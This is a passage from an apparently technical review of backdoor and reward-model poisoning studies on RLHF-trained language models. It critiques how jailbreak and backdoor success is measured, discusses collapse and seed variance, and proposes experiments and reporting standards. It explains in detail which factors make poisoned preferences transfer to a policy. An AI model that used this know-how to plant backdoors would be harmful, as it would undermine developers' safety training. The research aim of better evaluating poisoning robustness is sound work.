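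Disagreements this large also occur in bigger tests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight jailbreak methods on three models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching, but 2.7% when scored by a language model that judged whether each answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 answers they checked, 31 only translated the request back into English.

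Even a carefully measured success rate doesn't distinguish vague agreement from a detailed answer. Sanderson and colleagues note this and also report the reward gap, because their clean reward models tend to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers. The difference between the two measures affected their choice of settings. With a poisoned reward model, 0.5% and 2% SFT poison gave similarly high success rates, but the reward gap was larger at 2%, so success rate alone would have made the extra poison seem useless to the attacker.

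The reward gap is also an imperfect measure. It can widen because untriggered answers become safer, even if triggered ones stay the same. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe their reward gaps as consistent with GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, but the two sometimes diverge. In Llama 2 with 5% random poison, the gap doubled from 2.12 to 4.26 between the second and fifth epochs of DPO, while GPT-4's average rating of the triggered answers was 2.93 both times. After five epochs, GPT-4 rated the policy trained with 4% poison as more harmful than the one trained with 5% (3.43 against 2.93), but the reward gap was larger for the 5% policy.

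A clean reward model can also miss a change in harmfulness. When Wang and colleagues tested *RLHFPoison*'s length attack without a trigger, the average clean-reward score rose from 2.54 to 2.69, which suggests safer answers. But the share of answers that a separate classifier labeled harmful also rose, from 7.41% to 9.90%.

Prompts without the trigger give one baseline, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports a similar baseline alongside its attack success rate. A backdoor study also needs to test the same trigger on a policy trained with a clean reward model, as Rando and Tramèr did. Otherwise, a trigger that works as an ordinary jailbreak could be mistaken for a backdoor.

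### How a measure moves the threshold

Suppose a policy's compliance with triggered prompts rises smoothly as the poison rate increases. The table shows the results three common tests would give if every prompt had the same compliance rate, greedy decoding gave the more likely kind of answer, and a clean reward model scored compliant answers 6 points below refusals.

| Chance that a sampled answer complies | Success rate with greedy decoding | Success rate if any of eight samples counts | Average reward gap |
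|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 15% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0% | 57% | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0% | 94% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 100% | over 99% | 3.6 |

Greedy decoding produces a sharp threshold between 30% and 60%. Guo and colleagues counted the attack as successful if any of eight samples succeeded, which makes it look successful much earlier and hides most of the later growth. The average gap grows steadily, but small values are hard to distinguish from noise. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, Pathmanathan and colleagues' gap for Mistral was 0.54, −0.02, 0.67 and 0.37 after successive epochs, so a real gap of 0.6 would be hard to tell from those values.

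Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the jump under greedy decoding would be less abrupt than in the table. A researcher can easily check for this effect by drawing many samples per prompt. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B complied with none of 50 harmful requests when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 100 answers to each, with no jailbreak, their language-model judge found a success on half of the requests. If every request had the same compliance rate, that rate would be about 0.7% per answer, enough to give PPO about 15 compliant rollouts in one pass through harmless-base at 5% poison. The true rate may be lower, because a judge that takes the best of 100 answers has many chances to make a mistake. Even so, PPO could have compliant answers to reinforce when the success rate on single answers is zero.

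A cutoff for success can also create a threshold. Baumgärtner and colleagues' 82.8% minimum for reward-model accuracy had one exception, an attack that reached 11.2%, just above their 10% cutoff. With a 12% cutoff, that attack would have counted as a failure, and the minimum would have seemed to hold without exception.

Averages and counts can even lead to opposite conclusions. In the *RLHFPoison* attack on "How" questions, random label flips slightly increased the average length, but fewer than half of the answers were longer than the clean policy's. A few much longer answers could explain this, so a study should show the whole distribution.

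### Stock replies in the published samples

Rando and Tramèr's samples also suggest that PPO had narrowed what their policies would write. These are the 7B policy's most common replies to the eight printed prompts:

| Poison rate (share of harmless-base training pairs) | Most common reply without the trigger | Most common reply with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | "Sorry, what?" (6 of 8) | "Sorry, what?" (7 of 8) |
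| 1% | "Please don't do this." (5 of 8) | "Sorry?" (3 of 8) |
| 4% | "Please don't do this." (7 of 8) | "Please don't do this." (6 of 8) |
| 5% | "That is not true", sometimes with "at all" (5 of 8) | None repeated |
| 10% | An ellipsis (8 of 8) | None repeated |

The policy trained without poison repeats itself as much as the one trained with 4% poison, so the poison didn't cause the repetition. More likely causes are the PPO settings and a reward model that gives high scores to short, evasive replies. At 10% poison, the policy stopped answering untriggered prompts in words, but its average clean-reward score on them stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the change.

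At 1% poison, the printed answers of the 7B and 13B policies match word for word on all eight prompts with and without the trigger, and some of these answers are full sentences. Two separately trained models of different sizes would be unlikely to match so exactly, even if both had collapsed, so the paper may include one model's answers twice by mistake. The answers are therefore weak evidence that both sizes collapsed at 1%.

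Collapse makes a low attack success rate hard to interpret. One policy might have generated thousands of compliant answers to triggered prompts and learned to avoid them because the reward was too small. Another might have collapsed to "Please don't do this." before generating any. Both would refuse every test prompt, but only the first would be evidence that the policy resists the poisoned reward, because PPO would have had no compliant answers to reinforce in the second.

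Rando and Tramèr argue that the poor outputs don't affect their main contribution, because the policies still maximized the reward. That defense is reasonable for the successful attacks at 5% and 10% poisoning, but less convincing for the failures at lower rates. A policy can earn a high average reward from refusals on clean prompts without ever exploring the higher-scoring answers to triggered ones.

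The samples are greedy answers from finished policies, so they can't show how severe the collapse was during training. A policy with one dominant reply may still produce others when PPO samples from it. The test for blanket refusal, which added helpfulness data at 3% poison, doesn't show this either, because the paper includes no answers from that run. Counting distinct replies among the sampled rollouts at several points in training would show whether and when exploration stopped.

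### Sampling error and repeated runs

With 224 test prompts, a 50% success rate has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate policies, has a standard error of about 4.7 points. Sanderson and colleagues used 250 prompts in most tests but only 100 per condition in the two-trigger experiment, where the standard error would be 5 points. These errors are too small to explain a change from refusing almost everything to complying with most requests.

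But they cover only the choice of test prompts. Retraining the policy with a different random seed, which changes the order of the data and the sampled rollouts, could move the result much further. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning each model five times with only the seed changed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

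In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than it changed in response to any tested change to the data or training recipe. The share of responses that never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Other measures, including the language in which the model reasoned, barely changed. The variation in one measure therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much another will vary.

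Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning. PPO results could vary more between runs when compliant rollouts are rare, because one run may sample a few early and reinforce them while another samples none. Final success rates might then cluster near zero and near 100%, with an average that is far from both clusters.

The main poisoning studies don't measure this variation:

| Study | Repeated training runs with different seeds |
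|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | None reported |
| Wang and colleagues (*RLHFPoison*) | None reported |
| Sanderson and colleagues | None reported |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | None reported |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | None in the main results, whose ± figures show variation between six targets |

If runs at 4% and 5% poison each had an even chance of producing a backdoor, one run at each rate would show a failure at 4% and a success at 5% a quarter of the time. Rando and Tramèr saw this pattern in both the 7B and 13B policies, which would happen by luck only about 6% of the time if the runs were independent. But both policies trained against 7B reward models, possibly the same one at each poison rate, so an unusually weak reward model at 4% could have affected both. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole trend from 1% to 10%, but it could easily have moved the threshold by a percentage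 point or two.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes that the effect of a reward model's errors on the final policy may depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the type of policy, so a useful experiment would keep those fixed. It could start with clean SFT data and one reward model that reverses its preferences on triggered prompts but hasn't produced a backdoor in a standard run. Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward model at 4% poison is a good candidate. The experiment would then change one factor at a time.

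For trigger frequency, they could put the trigger in 1%, 4% or 16% of the PPO prompts.

Experiments that vary the number of PPO steps should keep the learning rate constant, so that the policy can't stop changing merely because the updates have shrunk. One eight-epoch run with regular checkpoints could then stand in for all shorter training runs too. In a smaller version of this test, apparently without a trigger, Wang and colleagues trained policies for one, two and three epochs of PPO against the same poisoned reward model. Longer training made the length attack more effective.

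Four epochs at a 4% trigger frequency and one epoch at 16% each contain about 6,800 triggered rollouts. If the researchers repeat the same triggered prompts in both runs, the runs differ mainly in the number of clean rollouts, about 163,000 in the longer run and 36,000 in the shorter one. Similarly strong backdoors would mean that the number of triggered rollouts matters most. A weaker backdoor in the longer run would suggest that clean updates were undoing it.

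The base rate is harder to change in isolation. Extra SFT on compliant answers would raise it but, like SFT poison, would normally shift the endpoint too. The researchers could avoid this by starting PPO from the modified model while calculating the penalty against the original one. They should also pair the compliant answers with prompts that lack the trigger, so that SFT doesn't teach the policy to associate the trigger with compliance. Measuring the rates would take many samples, because a rate of 0.1% gives only about ten compliant answers in 10,000.

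This design also tests whether training has converged. If a policy that starts at 0.1% compliance and one that starts at 50% both end near 5%, then 5% is probably the endpoint for that margin and penalty. If the first stays near zero and the second stays high, the low result is due to where training started.

The last comparison uses reward models of different sizes, trained on the same kind of data, with matched margins on triggered prompts. Multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant would match those margins but would also change the margins on clean prompts. It is better to adjust each model's poison rate and check that the clean margins stay similar. Researchers should measure both margins on the policy's own answers. When Wang and colleagues varied how long they trained the reward model, the version that most often preferred longer answers on test pairs led to the shortest answers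 after PPO.

The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation for weak transfer | More triggered prompts | More steps | Higher base rate, same KL reference | Larger reward model, same margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger is too rare | Backdoor appears within one epoch | Backdoor appears slowly, or not at all if clean updates undo it | Some improvement, still limited by trigger frequency | No change |
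| Training is too short | Backdoor appears sooner | Compliance keeps rising after the usual stopping point | Backdoor appears sooner | No change |
| The policy almost never complies | Little change until some rollouts comply | Long flat period, then growth at different times in different runs | Backdoor appears at the usual frequency and length | No change |
| The margin is too small for the KL penalty | Same low endpoint | Compliance levels off at a low rate | Compliance falls back to the same low rate | No change |
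| A small reward model misjudges the policy's answers | Little change | Reward rises without more harmful answers | Policy moves toward high-scoring evasions or nonsense | Backdoor becomes stronger |

The fourth row is the closest to real robustness, but that robustness would hold only for that margin and penalty. A wider margin or a smaller β should bring the backdoor back. More than one explanation may be true, so the researchers should test combinations of factors after changing each one separately. For instance, more steps might help only once the base rate is above 0.1%.

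Each setting needs several runs. Suppose two settings get three runs each, and three of the six runs produce a backdoor. Chance alone would put all three in the same setting 10% of the time. With four runs per setting and four backdoors, that falls to about 3%. Wang and colleagues report that a 7B experiment with one epoch of PPO takes about eight hours on eight A100 GPUs. At a similar speed, eight settings with four runs of eight epochs each would take roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. Researchers could save much of that by stopping runs once the backdoor is clearly established.

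### What a robustness claim should report

A study can make its negative results much easier to interpret without running the whole experiment. Before claiming that PPO resists a poisoned reward model, it should report:

- The reward margin between compliant and refusing answers that the policy itself wrote, for triggered and clean prompts separately. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on other models' text can mislead. If the policy never complies, the researchers can score compliant answers from a similar model, but they should say so. They should also give β and any normalization.
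- The number of triggered rollouts, and how many of them contained the response the poison rewards. Zero favored rollouts out of 2,000 would point to an exploration problem. Several hundred, followed by a return to refusal, would be much better evidence of robustness.
- Training curves for triggered prompts alone, showing the compliance rate, the reward and the number of different replies. The curves should come from sampled answers and show each run separately, with the learning rate alongside.
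- The KL divergence from the starting model, again separately for triggered prompts. In the two-outcome calculation, going from 1% to 60% compliance gives a divergence of about 2.1 on triggered prompts, but this adds only 0.1 to the overall average if 5% of prompts contain the trigger. A value near zero means the policy has barely moved. A large value without compliance may mean it has collapsed, because going from a stock refusal 10% of the time to nearly always gives about 2.3.
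- A positive control, meaning an attack that should transfer if the training works. The same attack with 10% or more of the data poisoned is the most direct choice, because the policy has to learn the same behavior. Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack is a weaker control, since PPO may only have to preserve what SFT taught. The length attack is a useful check that PPO can amplify a poisoned preference at all. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, with 5% of the labels flipped, it made 69% of answers longer than the clean policy's. If the control fails too, the study has shown only that its PPO run was too weak to test the claim.
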